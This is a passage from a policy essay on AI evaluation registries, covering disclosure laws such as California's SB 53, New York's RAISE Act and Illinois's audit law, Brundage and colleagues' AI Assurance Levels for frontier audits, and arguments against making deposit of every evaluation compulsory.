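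Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, meaning everyone needs it but no single organisation gains enough to build it alone. The usual remedies are public money and a legal duty to contribute.

### What the AI laws and accords require

Several recent laws and agreements make AI developers disclose more about safety. None was written to supply a registry, and some would help one more than others.

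| Text | Who it covers | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Reports to the EU's AI Office that include evaluation results |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Public safety frameworks, and incident reports to the state |
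| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |

The EU code comes closest to requiring standard documents. It includes a form on which developers describe a model's properties, training and energy use, but the form doesn't set a format for test results. For the most capable models, developers send results to the AI Office in a separate report, and the public gets a summary at most.

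SB 53 is more useful to a registry because its disclosures are public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a layout, so a registry would have to write a converter for each company or copy the results by hand. Developers may also leave out trade secrets and details that would threaten security if published.

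The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but not to share those records. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the state published those reports, a registry could use them for its records of findings that have no score.

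Illinois and the White House rely on auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could also include a format for reporting tests.

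These duties fall on developers, while a third-party registry depends on independent testers. The audit rules may still bring the registry more results, because a company that has to hire an auditor will probably pay for more outside testing.

### Audits and assurance levels

An audit can reveal unpublished tests that do not appear in a registry. If a developer tests ten variants and publishes one score, the registry receives a single valid record, but an auditor with access to the developer's logs could count the other nine.

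How much an auditor can find depends on what the company lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

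Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require more access to private information and less reliance on the companies' own statements. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge that the practice still has far to go.

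A registry could store the assurance level next to each audit finding, so that readers know whether "no serious problems found" came from reading the company's documents or from a much deeper inspection. The level should stay separate from the tester's accreditation, since even an accredited firm can only do a shallow audit if the company gives it little access.

The paper also recommends that audit findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and a registry is a good place to do this. An auditor could list the model version and safeguards that a finding depends on. The registry's software could then mark the finding as out of date when the developer announces a change to either, though it would miss unannounced changes.

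Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Shared records would make it easier for this body to compare results when several auditors had tested the same model, and to question any auditor whose results regularly differed from the others'.

### The case against compulsory deposit

A legal duty to deposit every evaluation would fill many of the gaps in today's registries, but there are good reasons to hesitate.

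People game reporting requirements. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and so could depositing results in a registry. Every Eval Ever contains over 42,000 runs with the platform marked "unknown", and if a law made that field compulsory, many testers would probably still enter "unknown". A developer could also call every disappointing run a pilot to avoid reporting it, and closing that loophole would mean making people report every unfinished experiment. Spot checks against logs would discourage this, but somebody would have to pay for them.

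Laws also change more slowly than tests, which change every few months. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that US officials had warned against rules for the CVE programme that could limit its ability to adapt.

An early choice of file format can become a burden, as it did for the PDB. Its first format, based on 80-column punch cards, limited each file to 99,999 atoms and 62 chains, so depositors had to split very large structures across several files until the archive changed its main format in 2014. Journals did not have to rewrite their policies, because they had required deposit in the archive without specifying a format.

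An AI law should follow that example. Listing the fields in version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever's schema would lock in a format that cannot yet describe several models working together. The law could instead require a record in whatever format an approved registry currently uses. The registry's maintainers would then have power over what evaluators must report, which makes the lack of a rule on conflicts of interest more serious.

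The work of filling in records would fall unevenly on small evaluators. A group that runs 60 tests a year and needs four hours to fill in each full record by hand would spend 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. If the group's harness exported a valid record that took ten minutes to check, the total would fall to ten hours. Groups that write their own software, run uplift studies or attack models by hand would therefore spend the most time on records. If the law also carried fines, some volunteers would probably stop publishing.

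A duty to publish could reduce outside testing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on private information. If every such assessment led to a public record, some developers might give fewer testers access.

A lighter requirement would avoid most of these problems. Conferences, funders and public buyers could require a short record (the tester, model version, benchmark, score, date and platform) as a condition of acceptance, funding or a contract. Only evaluators with substantial public funding would have to complete the full schema, and their grants could cover the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, and the same contracts could require suppliers to deposit their results in the registry. This would reach developers and testing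 companies, which conferences mostly cannot.

The hospital could try this on a small scale without waiting for a law. Its call for bids could require each supplier to cite independent tests by their registry identifiers and to have any test without one added to the registry.
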